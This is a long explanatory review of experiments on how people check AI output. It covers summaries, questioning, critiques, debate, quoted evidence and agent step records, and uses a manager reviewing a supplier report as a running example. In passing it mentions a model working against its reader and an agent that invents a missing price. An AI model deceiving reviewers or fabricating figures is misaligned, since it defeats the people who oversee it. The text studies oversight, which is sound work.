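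As the limit shrank, the models first stated the same rules more concisely. Below 150 tokens, they all began to leave rules out. Opus was best at keeping the rules that applied to the most phrases. This makes sense for average accuracy but gives rare exceptions the lowest priority. The one-year minimum term in the supplier contract is such an exception, because it matters in few situations but costs a great deal in one of them. A summariser that ranks facts by how often they apply would drop it early, even if it summarised the contract itself.

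Being good at a task did not make a model good at summarising it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated 93 percent of the phrases correctly, not far behind Opus, but its best summary helped Gemma only about as much as 15 examples did. A manager who picks a summariser for its skill at analysing contracts could still get poor summaries.

The researchers also scrambled the word order in some of the examples. When the evidence conflicted, Opus often stated no rule for word order, while Sonnet still stated one even when half the examples were wrong. Leaving out the rule protects the reader from a false one. But a reviewer's job is to find bad evidence, and she won't learn that there is any unless the summary also mentions the conflict.

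The researchers call their test a toy setting and warn that the results may not apply to real research, and that summaries do not help if the model writing them is working against the person who reads them. The reader in the experiment was also a model, Gemma, which doesn't get tired by the hundredth example or read the summary on one day and the examples on the next. The experiment therefore leaves out much of what went wrong for human readers in the other studies.

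There is less evidence on readers who have both the summary and the source. *Your saved summary is an index, not evidence* cites a 2025 preprint by Verma and colleagues in which eight physicians each worked through eight cases. They did no worse with a summary beside the full patient chart, which they still used, than with the chart alone. With so few physicians, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit or harm.

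### What is known about reading order

The best supported conclusion from these experiments is that a reader who has seen the source should not rely on her memory of it when she checks a summary later. Three experiments with people support this, at delays from minutes to two days, and active review protected readers only partly. None of the experiments gave people the same flawed documents in different orders and counted the errors they caught.

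The evidence against reading the summary first is weaker. It comes from the shopping experiment, in which people corrected their first impression when they read the source. The greater danger is probably that readers stop at the summary. Using the summary and the source together worked best in the experiment with invented languages and did no harm in the small one with physicians. This makes it the most promising arrangement, though it also saves the least reading.

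The manager used the summaries to choose which 50 reports to read in full, so she already has a first impression of those reports. She can limit its effect by comparing each summary with the open report, and by looking at the prices and cancellation terms in the report before she rereads what the summary says about them. Reading order makes no difference for the other 150 reports, because she never opens them.

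## Experiments in which reviewers question a model or read its arguments

A summary limits the manager to what the model included, but she can ask questions to direct the model to the parts of the supplier report that worry her. A critique can also point out errors she would not have thought to ask about. Either method could help her catch a larger share of the errors without reading the full report, provided she can tell the model's good answers from its bad ones.

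### How questions and critiques are meant to work

Asking a model a question can make it state a claim that the reader can check. Suppose a report gives the yearly cost as $1.4 million on page 23 and a monthly fee of $340,000 on page 31. A manager who is skimming could easily miss both figures. If she asks what the company would pay each month and the model answers $340,000, she can work out that this is about $4.1 million a year. Comparing that with the stated yearly cost shows her that one of the pages is wrong, though not which.

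With a critique, the model rather than the manager looks for the clash. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) assume in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that a flaw is easier to confirm than to find. The manager might have to read 40 pages to find the clash, but she can confirm it by reading two pages and doing one multiplication. The advantage is smaller for omissions. If a critic suspects that the contract has a minimum term, the manager still has to search the contract, unless the critic has read it and can name the clause.

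Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, present a mathematical model in which an AI's answer should count as evidence only if the person can carry out a check that has a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the AI replies. In their example, an AI tells a conference organiser that a schedule is free of conflicts. If the schedule has to meet 20 requirements and she checks one of them, chosen at random, against fixed records, she has at least a 1 in 20 chance of exposing a faulty schedule, however persuasive the AI is. Questions that only ask for clarification can help her decide what to check, but they add no evidence.

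Extra checks can also lead a reviewer to reject a sound text. The reviewer in this model rejects a claim as soon as one check fails, and a check on a true claim can fail because the AI answers badly or the reviewer makes a mistake. If a true claim passes each check 95 percent of the time, it passes all ten with a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. A real reviewer would probably look again before rejecting the text, which takes more time.

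### Early experiments

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI had people look for flaws in short summaries. Some worked alone, while others also saw eight critiques from a model. One set of summaries contained planted errors designed to be hard to spot. People found these errors 27 percent of the time on their own and 45 percent of the time with the critiques. The researchers told everyone to read only as much of the source text as they needed, so a careful full reading might have caught more than 27 percent.

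The writers of these summaries then judged whether each criticism was valid. The valid share was about the same with help (71 percent) as without it (73 percent). But people with help made more criticisms, so the number of valid ones per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96, and the number of invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39.

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues let people chat freely with an unreliable model while answering multiple-choice questions. One task used questions from specialist exams. The other used questions about stories of about 5,000 words and allowed five minutes per question, too little time to read the story. People with the model scored about 10 points higher than the model alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. The timed task resembles the manager's position, since she also wants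 answers about a document she has no time to read. But each result comes from only four people, because the researchers excluded one participant per task who did far better unaided than the rest.

OpenAI then trained CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4, to find bugs in code written by ChatGPT. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested it in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* by paying programmers to plant subtle bugs. CriticGPT caught substantially more of them than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and took about 50 minutes per review. It also reported more nonexistent bugs and made more trivial complaints than they did.

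Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's critique caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone. They reported fewer invented bugs than it did, but more than unaided reviewers. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own, so they mainly filtered out false alarms. McAleese and colleagues also found that longer critiques were more likely to include the planted bug but also more likely to include an invented one. A manager who asks for every possible problem should therefore expect to spend more time dismissing groundless ones.

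Critics still struggle to catch omissions. Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers for *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, and the seven that no AI system caught were all deletions.

### Questioning a model that is usually right

In these early experiments, help from a model raised people's scores. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) set a harder test in *Confirmation bias*. They asked whether people who question a model do better than people who simply believe it.

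In their first study, 192 people each answered four questions with two possible answers. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language, so few participants would know the answers. Participants gave a first guess, questioned the model and then answered again, taking about seven minutes per question. They knew the model was usually right but not always. It had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly beforehand. Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before questioning it.

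The researchers taught everyone the tactics that had seemed to work for Bowman and colleagues' participants. These included asking for specific facts, turning each option into a true-or-false question, and restarting the conversation to see whether the model repeated its claims. Restarting mattered because the model tended to stick to its mistakes.

People were right 55 percent of the time before the conversation and 71 percent afterwards. They would have scored 75 percent by accepting the model's original answer every time.

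Each of the 192 people had one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of them (37.5 percent) answered it correctly. To reach 71 percent overall, they must have been right on about 82 percent of the questions that the model had got right. There were three times as many of these questions, so the 18 percent they got wrong outnumbered the 72 correct answers on questions the model had missed. A manager who questions a mostly sound report could likewise reject more correct figures than wrong ones.

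Even the 37.5 percent overstates what the questioning achieved. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model simply gave the right answer this time. In 12 others, the participant had made a mistake, already knew the answer, looked it up in the rules or learned nothing useful. The remaining 40 people, about a fifth of all participants, caught the model in a contradiction or pieced together the right answer from its replies.

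Reading arguments for both answers had no significant effect on overall accuracy, which was 73 percent with the arguments and 69 percent without. It did improve accuracy on the questions the model had got wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison, so it is weaker evidence than their main results.

The methods section names GPT-3.5 as the model that people questioned, although the paper mentions GPT-4 elsewhere. Both are far behind current models. Better models are right more often, so it would be harder for reviewers to do better by questioning them than by simply accepting their answers. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions will not expose a model that is wrong but consistent.

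### Why more conversation went with worse answers

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed Bowman and colleagues' data to see why those participants had beaten the model. On the exam questions, people who answered correctly had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. In both datasets, people who continued the conversation past one turn were less likely to be right.

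One explanation is that participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. This strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone, even if no one judges the model's reasoning. It works less well as models improve, because people then know fewer things that the model doesn't.

The pattern does not prove that asking more questions made people less accurate. They may have asked more about hard questions, which they would have got wrong more often anyway. The pattern also did not appear in the timed stories, where people sent about 4.5 messages before both right and wrong answers, so the explanation does not account for the gain on that task, which is the closest to document review.

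### Checking an answer after seeing it

In Recchia and colleagues' second study, people could check the model's answers against outside sources. The 106 participants, all freelancers, each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they made a first guess, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then spent about 20 minutes searching the web without AI. GPT-4 was again right 75 percent of the time. Half the participants also received a list of questions GPT-4 had suggested for checking its answer.

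Final accuracy was 73 percent with the list and 74 percent without it. Another ten people, who searched the web without seeing any AI answer, also scored 73 percent. That group is too small for a precise comparison, but its two best members scored higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers.

Participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than before it, even when the answer was wrong. This also happened among those who stood to earn $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and people may have grown more confident each time they verified one. Similarly, a manager who confirms the supplier's address and product list could become surer of a price she hasn't checked.

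Confirmation bias may be only part of the explanation. The questions were hard for non-experts, and some of the web pages they found may have seemed to support the wrong answer. But the result suggests a risk with spot checks: checking the claims that are easiest to verify can make reviewers more confident without testing the doubtful ones.

### Reading arguments for both sides

One remedy is to have a model argue against the answer as well as for it. In experiments on debate, two copies of a model defend opposite answers and a person decides between them. Researchers usually compare debate with a single adviser, a model that argues for one answer.

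*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a more recent model, Claude Opus 4.5, for both roles. Participants judged claims about little-known developments in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, whereas an earlier experiment, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), used claims about COVID-19.

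| Share of correct judgements | Before single adviser | After single adviser | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues | 51.3% | 48.8% | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | 61.4% | 60.0% | 63.2% | 70.1% |

In both experiments, people improved after reading a debate but not after hearing from a single adviser. In the COVID-19 experiment, the single adviser also tended to make people more confident whether or not they were right.

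These gains are less impressive than they look. Carro and colleagues recruited people so that about half started with a false belief about the topic, and the debate group's initial accuracy was below the 50 percent expected from guessing. The percentages fit a group of about 92 people, too few to show that its final score of 57.6 percent was better than guessing. The single adviser defended the false claim half the time. Real models are usually right far more often, so a debate that leads to more accurate answers than this adviser may not be more accurate than simply trusting a good model.

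Carro and colleagues also combined the votes of several people who had read the same debate, weighting each vote by confidence. The combined votes were right 65.3 percent of the time. Discussion after the debate did not improve people's accuracy, so an office that wants several opinions on a disputed claim might do better to collect them separately than to hold a meeting.

In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) measured how arguments on both sides affect people's decisions when an AI is right and when it is wrong. They asked 450 people in Germany to look through a simulated social media feed, report illegal posts and choose the law each post broke. A third had no AI help. Another third saw one suggested law with a short explanation. The rest saw arguments for and against several laws, but the AI did not pick one. Everyone with AI help received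 correct advice on one illegal post and incorrect advice on another.

| Result | One suggested law with an explanation | Arguments for and against several laws |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choice when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Correct choice when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

The arguments helped most when the AI favoured a law close to the right one. When it favoured an irrelevant law, people given the ordinary explanation more often noticed the mistake by themselves, so the arguments helped less. The arguments did not improve the written reasons people gave for their reports, so someone can reach the right decision without being better able to justify it.

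These results allow another break-even calculation. The arguments gained 28 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lost 4.7 when it was right. If q is the share of cases in which the AI is wrong, the arguments improve overall accuracy when

28q > 4.7(1 − q)

This is true when q is above about 14 percent. However, the loss of 4.7 points was not statistically significant. The true loss could be zero, in which case the arguments would help at any error rate, or as large as 13 points, which would raise the break-even error rate to about 32 percent. If a model is wrong once in a hundred cases, reading its arguments may therefore take time and help little or not at all, unless its rare errors are very harmful.

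The experiment also changed two things at once, because one group saw a verdict and the other saw arguments without a verdict. The improvement may have come partly from removing the verdict, since people can't defer to a recommendation they never see. The AI's error also differed: it was a highlighted law in one version and stronger arguments for that law in the other. A manager who first reads that the price is correct and then asks for the opposing case has already seen a verdict, unlike the people who saw only arguments.

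### Two questions about the supplier report

Suppose the manager has reached the yearly cost of $1.4 million and asks the model, "Is this correct?" or "Which passage supports this figure?" What she learns depends on which documents the model has.

| Question | The model has only the report | The model also has the price list |
|---|---|---|
| "Is this correct?" | It may notice that the monthly fee on page 31 implies a different figure; a plain "yes" gives her nothing to check | It may notice the $4.1 million; a plain "yes" still gives her nothing to check |
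| "Which passage supports this figure?" | It can only point to other pages of the report, which may repeat the error | It can point to a line in the price list, where she can read $4.1 million herself |

If a reviewer asks a model whether a figure is correct, a "yes" is not evidence by Zhang and colleagues' standard, because the model can answer "yes" whether or not the figure is right. Sekwenz and colleagues' results suggest that she would often follow a wrong verdict, even if it came with an explanation. If the model that wrote the report also answers the question, it may repeat its mistake. A "no" is more useful if it comes with a reason, because she can check the reason as she would a critique.

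If the reviewer asks the model "Which passage supports this figure?", she can check its answer against the price list. The model might cite the wrong line or invent one, but she would see that when she looked. If the model finds no supporting passage, she has reason to search the list herself, though the figure could still be right.

None of these experiments compared the two questions directly. The closest evidence on the second question comes from Recchia and colleagues' second study, which gave participants lists of suggested questions. One was about the exact meaning of a Lojban word, which participants could look up in a dictionary. The lists did not improve accuracy, and experts thought only about 40 percent of the questions were likely to help. A question that leads to a source is useful only if it concerns the claim that is wrong, and the manager doesn't know which of the report's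 200 claims that is.

Recchia and colleagues' participants had been told to question the model, but a busy manager may not bother. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites earlier studies in which people working on hard tasks accepted a model's first answer without asking anything further.

A reviewer who questions a model about a contract can still miss an exception. If she asks which passage supports cancellation on 30 days' notice, a model that has the contract can quote a real clause that says exactly that, and she may stop reading before she reaches the clause that rules out cancellation in the first year. If she asks for every passage that restricts cancellation, a good model might find that clause. But if the model replies that there are none, she has no passage to check and can confirm the answer only by reading the contract.

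## Experiments in which reviewers are given evidence, source links or a record of steps

Before asking which passage supports a figure, a manager has to pick the right figure to ask about. A tool can spare her that choice by showing a quotation, a link or a record of the AI's steps next to every claim. It can also flag the claims the AI is least certain about. How much this helps depends partly on whether the tool also gives its own verdict.

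### Sending the uncertain cases to people

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested whether people and an AI check facts better together than either does alone. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini gave to users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority view as correct.

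They also trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to rate the sentences. It split each sentence into factual claims, searched the web, selected word-for-word quotations, wrote an explanation of what the quotations implied for each claim, and rated the whole sentence.

The researchers measured the AI's confidence by running it 50 times on each sentence instead of asking how confident it was. They discarded any output that failed an automatic format check, which left about 33 per sentence on average. The more common verdict became the AI's rating, and the share of outputs that agreed with it became the confidence score. If 20 of 33 outputs call a sentence accurate, for example, confidence is 61 percent. With two possible verdicts, the score is always at least 50 percent. The scores were fairly well calibrated, so the AI was right more often when its confidence was higher.

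Next, 475 paid online participants rated the sentences without help. For each possible cut-off in the AI's confidence, the researchers calculated how accurate the ratings would be if they used the AI's rating for every sentence above it and the participants' majority vote for the rest. They chose 62 percent, one of the cut-offs with the highest accuracy. The AI's confidence was at or below 62 percent for 280 sentences, 15 percent of the total.

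| Who decides | Correct ratings, all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of several people | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
| AI, with people deciding the 280 uncertain sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

An appendix to the paper gives 84.7 percent for the majority vote, which is still below the AI's score. People improved the result because the uncertain sentences were harder for the AI than for them. On those 280 sentences, the AI was right 60.5 percent of the time and the majority vote 71.3 percent, or 84.5 percent when people saw the evidence. Over the whole set, the AI alone gave about 236 wrong ratings. The number fell to 205 when unaided people rated the uncertain sentences, and to 167 when people who saw the evidence rated them.

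About 125 of those 167 errors were in sentences that the AI rated confidently, so no person looked at them. Even if reviewers had made no mistakes on the uncertain sentences, total accuracy would have reached only about 93.5 percent. The manager's triage has the same limit. Comparing runs also cannot reveal a mistake that the AI makes every time, such as a price taken from the same outdated list.

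The 89.3 percent is probably slightly too high, because the researchers chose the cut-off using the same sentences and ratings they used to measure the result. But other cut-offs below 74 percent also beat the AI alone, so the finding does not depend on choosing exactly 62.

The further rise to 91.3 percent is harder to interpret because the people who saw the evidence took part later, and many could have practised on earlier rounds of the task. Another part of the study is a better test of the evidence because separate groups saw different kinds of help at about the same time.

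### Showing the evidence with or without a verdict

Jain and colleagues divided participants into ten groups averaging 72 people each. One group worked without AI help, and the other nine saw different parts of the AI's output. All ten could search the web. The table gives the main results for single raters on the 280 uncertain sentences. A dash means the paper gives no exact percentage in its text.

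| What people saw | Right overall | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations and reasoning, no verdict | – | Higher | No clear change |
| Verdict alone | – | Higher | No clear change |
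| Verdict and confidence score | – | Higher | Lower |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence score | – | 84% | Lower |
| Two full outputs, arguing for opposite verdicts | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

The 45 percent is calculated from the other figures in its row and the AI's accuracy of 60.5 percent. People who saw the quotations, the reasoning and the verdict followed the AI most closely, which helped them when it was right and hurt them when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. When the AI was wrong, people who saw all three plus a confidence score had about 47 percent lower odds of answering correctly than without help. With only a verdict and a confidence score, the odds were about 30 percent lower. A verdict alone had no statistically significant harmful effect, so the evidence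 for overreliance is strongest when a verdict comes with something that seems to support it.

Quotations selected by the AI helped people when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. One reason may be that the AI sometimes found a good source but drew the wrong conclusion from it, and a person who saw only the source could still draw the right one. Unselected search results gave people more to read with no clear benefit, so part of the AI's contribution was picking out the relevant lines.

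The overall gain of 6 percentage points from quotations is less certain than it looks. If none of the nine kinds of help had any effect, chance would still produce a difference this convincing in at least one of them roughly one time in five. Every kind of help, including quotations, made people slower, and search results on their own slowed them most.

Paying for accuracy did not eliminate overreliance. The researchers offered some participants a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80 percent of their ratings were correct. People who saw the quotations, reasoning and verdict still did worse than unaided people when the AI was wrong. With the bonus, people who saw only the evidence scored 72.4 percent and unaided people scored 68.9 percent, a difference that was no longer statistically significant.

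The benefit also faded as raters gained experience. In a later round, unaided people got 74.1 percent of the uncertain sentences right, up from 67.3 percent, and seeing the quotations no longer made a significant difference. Seeing the full output, including the verdict and confidence score, lowered accuracy to 70.0 percent. The researchers attribute the better unaided scores to practice, although the more capable raters may also have been more likely to come back. Either way, an office that tests a checking tool on new staff could overestimate how much it will help them a few months later.

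### Quotations and verdicts in court files

A study of court files seems to contradict the DeepMind result, because reviewers who saw a verdict with quotations became faster and more accurate. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, studied lawsuits over unpaid debts. A default judgment is a ruling against someone who never responded to the lawsuit, so no opponent points out flaws in the claim. The Superior Court of Los Angeles receives up to 30,000 requests for default judgments in debt cases each year, and its staff spend about four minutes on each. In an audit of 188 cases that the court had approved, 4 percent had a defect that should have prevented the judgment, 10 percent had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32 percent had errors that the company suing should have corrected first. A case could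 have more than one kind of defect.

The researchers built an assistant with GPT-4.1. For each legal requirement, it first picks quotations and tables from the case file. A program then looks for each one in the original document and discards any it cannot find. The model uses only the remaining quotations and tables to write a short explanation and a verdict of "satisfied" or "not satisfied". The reviewer can click on a quotation to see it highlighted on the original page.

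Sixty-six law students received 80 minutes of training and then had 12 cases each to review, with a limit of 10 minutes per case. The files averaged about 55 pages. Researchers randomly chose which students could use the assistant, and compared 204 reviews with it and 204 without. Three research assistants checked each case, and the researchers used the majority view as the right answer.

With the assistant, accuracy per requirement rose by an average of 5.3 percentage points, and review time per requirement fell by an average of 12.8 seconds, or about a quarter. For a case with seven requirements, that saves about a minute and a half. An asterisk in the table marks a statistically significant change.

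| Legal requirement | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI | Accuracy of AI alone | Reduction in errors | Reduction in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents prove the date of the last payment, and the lawsuit meets the legal deadline | 78% | 88% | 87% | 47%* | 34%* |
| Documents prove the balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 94% | 62%* | 30%* |
| Documents prove the debtor's last known address | 85% | 92% | 89% | 48%* | 31%* |
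| Documents show every later owner of the debt | 88% | 93% | 92% | 44% | 18% |
| A contract or statement shows that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 98% | 96% | 60% | 7% |
| The file contains a valid sworn declaration | 97% | 99% | 98% | 57% | 30%* |
| The amount requested does not exceed the original claim | 90% | 91% | 93% | 5% | 24%* |

Accuracy improved most for the payment date, the balance and the address, which students had to search many pages to find. The assistant could take them straight to the relevant line, and checking that line takes much less time than finding it. Tracing the owners of a debt requires more reasoning, and the time saved on that task was smaller and might be due to chance.

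Accuracy reflects both missed defects and false alarms, and most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. Students without the assistant caught about 67 of 89 defects and raised about 145 false alarms, while students with it caught about 75 and raised about 77. These counts are calculated from the published percentages. A student who cannot find the payment date in a long file may conclude that it is missing, and a quotation from the file corrects that mistake.

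The catch rate changed much more than the last row of the table suggests. Students found 11 of 18 excessive requests without the assistant and 17 of 18 with it, but their false alarms also rose, from about 13 to 18, so overall accuracy barely changed. For someone who would otherwise owe too much money, the extra catches probably matter more than the extra false alarms. Students caught 3 of 6 defects concerning who owned the debt, with or without the assistant. Six defects are too few to judge whether it helped, but a quotation is naturally less useful when the defect is a missing document.

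Students rejected most of the AI's wrong verdicts, but they sometimes relied on it too much, accepting wrong ones on questions that unaided students got right. This overreliance did less damage than in the DeepMind experiment because the assistant was wrong less often. It erred on 2 to 13 percent of the questions, depending on the requirement, while the DeepMind AI erred on 39.5 percent of the 280 uncertain sentences.

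The DeepMind figures give a rough idea of when adding a verdict is worthwhile. Compared with quotations alone, adding the reasoning and the verdict raised accuracy by about 7 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 19 when it was wrong. With q again as the share of cases in which the AI is wrong, the addition helps overall when

7(1 − q) > 19q

This is true when q is below about 27 percent. All the court assistant's error rates are well below that, so its verdicts could improve average accuracy even if reviewers sometimes accepted a wrong one. The comparison assumes that law students rely on an AI the same way online fact-checkers do, which nobody has tested. Like the manager's first calculation, it also treats all errors as equally serious.

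None of the law students saw the quotations without the verdicts, so the experiment cannot show which of the two helped. Worledge and colleagues cite an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues that comes closer to separating their effects. Among 206 law students who worked on legal complaints, AI highlighting in the original document cut working time by 30 percent with no measured loss of quality. AI summaries alone improved neither time nor quality.

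The students were also new to this work and used the assistant for only a few hours. The court's staff have more experience, and the DeepMind raters benefited less as they became more experienced. But the students had a checklist and more time per case than court staff do. Worledge and colleagues expect unaided reviewers to catch fewer defects under real time pressure, so the assistant's advantage could be larger in court.

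### Checking an agent's record of steps

Some AI agents do a task over many steps, such as finding prices on several websites and working out the total. They keep a record of their plan, actions and screenshots so that a person can follow how they reached the answer. Like a summary, this record can leave out important details.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments at Microsoft Research on records of an agent's steps. Each experiment had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company, and used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser.

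In the first experiment, participants supervised the agent on three tasks at once. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems, one of nine attempts to order a pizza ended in a mistake, as did five of ten attempts to list a website's tuna appetisers. The third task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and ten of twelve attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common error, made six times, was to estimate the youth ticket price when the agent could not find it. Only three participants noticed this, and none of them arrived at the right answer.

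Participants found the record long and repetitive, even though it summarized each group of steps. Many looked mainly at the final answer and checked the record only if something seemed wrong. One noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but trusted it anyway.

The second experiment tested three shorter displays of finished tasks. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions. A "citation" display gave a short written justification. A "specification" display listed the requirements for a correct answer and the assumptions the agent had made. In all three, participants could click through to screenshots that supported the main points.

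| Display | Wrong answers recognised | Right answers recognised | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgements. Each display also came with different tasks, so some of the difference may be due to how hard the tasks were. Still, the ranking fits the reasons participants gave for accepting wrong answers. They often said the agent had approached the task sensibly, and one wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable".

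Readers can miss a wrong step in a reasonable process because they tend to check whether they would have done the same things, rather than whether each one worked. For the aquarium, anyone would look up the ticket prices, multiply them by four visits and compare the total with the price of a pass. This plan is right even if the agent invented one of the prices. If an agent prepared the supplier report, its record might similarly show that it opened the price list, found the yearly cost and compared it with two competitors. These steps look the same whether the agent copied $4.1 million or $1.4 million. By Zhang and colleagues' standard, agreeing with the plan is not evidence that the figure is right. To check the figure, the manager has to find the step where the agent read the price list and open the list.

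The third experiment tested a redesigned display meant to make this easier. It combined the list of requirements and assumptions with the full record. Clicking a requirement took the reader to the relevant screenshot and text, from which she could open the website. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the original display and four with the redesigned one. Half the answers were wrong.

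| Result | Original display | Redesigned display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when they recognised a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The percentages correspond to 35 and 37 correct judgements out of 48, and the small difference came entirely from how participants judged right answers. Based on the published averages, they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display and so caught 54 percent either way, but they were more confident about the ones they missed when they used the redesigned display. With only 12 participants, the saving of about 40 seconds could be due to chance, and the size of the rise in confidence is very uncertain.

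The extra confidence may have come from the green ticks next to the requirements. The researchers prepared the display by hand from the agent's own account, so any requirement the agent wrongly recorded as met also received a tick. The links had a related weakness because they led to the pages the agent had relied on. One participant said it was possible to check single facts but not whether the agent's search had been complete.

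Participants often checked the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed an error elsewhere. Participants who searched the web in Recchia and colleagues' study may have gained false confidence in the same way, by confirming true statements around a wrong answer.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong with no obvious sign of failure. They often missed the hidden defects while remaining highly confident. Some ran only general checks that could not have exposed them, and others saw evidence of a defect but misread it. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a study of four software engineers who became less attentive as a task went on and overlooked details of what the assistant had produced.

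### Whether the help leads back to the source

One explanation for many of these results is that help works when it sends the reader back to the source and fails when it replaces it. The DeepMind raters did best with quotations they had to interpret themselves. The law students could go from each verdict to a line in the file. The flowchart also led people to screenshots, but it put the agent's process first, and people using it recognised the fewest wrong answers.

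Two experiments measured whether people opened the sources. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people eight hard factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an AI answer, and half of these answers were wrong. Some answers included an explanation, some three links to websites, some both and some neither.

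| What came with the AI's answer | People who agreed when it was right | People who agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People agreed with many of the wrong answers because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong on their own. Explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Links made them more likely to agree with right answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones, as the source explanation predicts.

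But 189 of the 308 people never opened a link. When the AI was wrong, people answered correctly 19.5 percent of the time with no links, 24.2 percent with links they did not open, and 37.0 percent when they opened at least one. Just over half of the improvement therefore came from the quarter of cases in which someone opened a link. The rest may have come from the links' presence, which perhaps prompted people to think more carefully. The people who opened links may also have been more careful to begin with.

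Among people who opened a source, 63 percent still gave the wrong answer, although the websites were real and generally accurate. A reader given a link to a whole page has to find the relevant line, whereas the DeepMind quotations and the highlighted court files led directly to it.

An explanation can also contain evidence against its own conclusion. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, the AI's answer was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7 percent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3 percent when it was consistent. Readers can therefore sometimes use the figures in an explanation to test the answer.

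In *Show me the evidence* (2026), Warren, Shklovski and colleagues asked 208 people to judge an AI's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. Two evidence documents were one click away in the same window, and only three people never opened any. Of the people who saw no explanation, 83 percent opened every document, compared with 55 or 57 percent of those who saw an explanation, depending on its type.

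People who saw explanations read less of the source, but there was no clear increase in overreliance. They accepted 32 or 39 percent of the wrong verdicts, depending on the type of explanation, compared with 36 percent for people without an explanation, and the differences were not statistically significant. One reason may be that the explanations quoted the documents and described how each passage bore on the verdict. Most people also still opened at least one document. The task encouraged caution too, because participants could choose "do more research" instead of accepting a verdict, and they did not accept 27 percent of the correct verdicts.

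The result for the redesigned Microsoft display is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that access to sources helps reviewers catch errors. Its links led back to the screenshots and websites, yet participants caught no more errors with it. Their task was harder than checking a single quotation, because they had to choose among many links and the agent's mistake could be in a page it never visited. With either display, many participants also used the browser to redo the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the two.

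A source therefore seems to help most when the tool selects a short passage directly relevant to the doubtful claim. The manager would probably do better with the line from the price list beside the report's yearly cost than with a green tick, a list of steps or a link to the whole price list. For the cancellation terms, she would need the whole clause and any exceptions to it, because the tool can leave out the passage that matters.

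People were probably at their most careful in these experiments because they all knew that checking was the task. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that controlled research on oversight relies mostly on artificial checking tasks. One of the Microsoft participants admitted that they could stop paying attention when using such systems in everyday life, and a reviewer who doesn't read a quotation gets no help from it.

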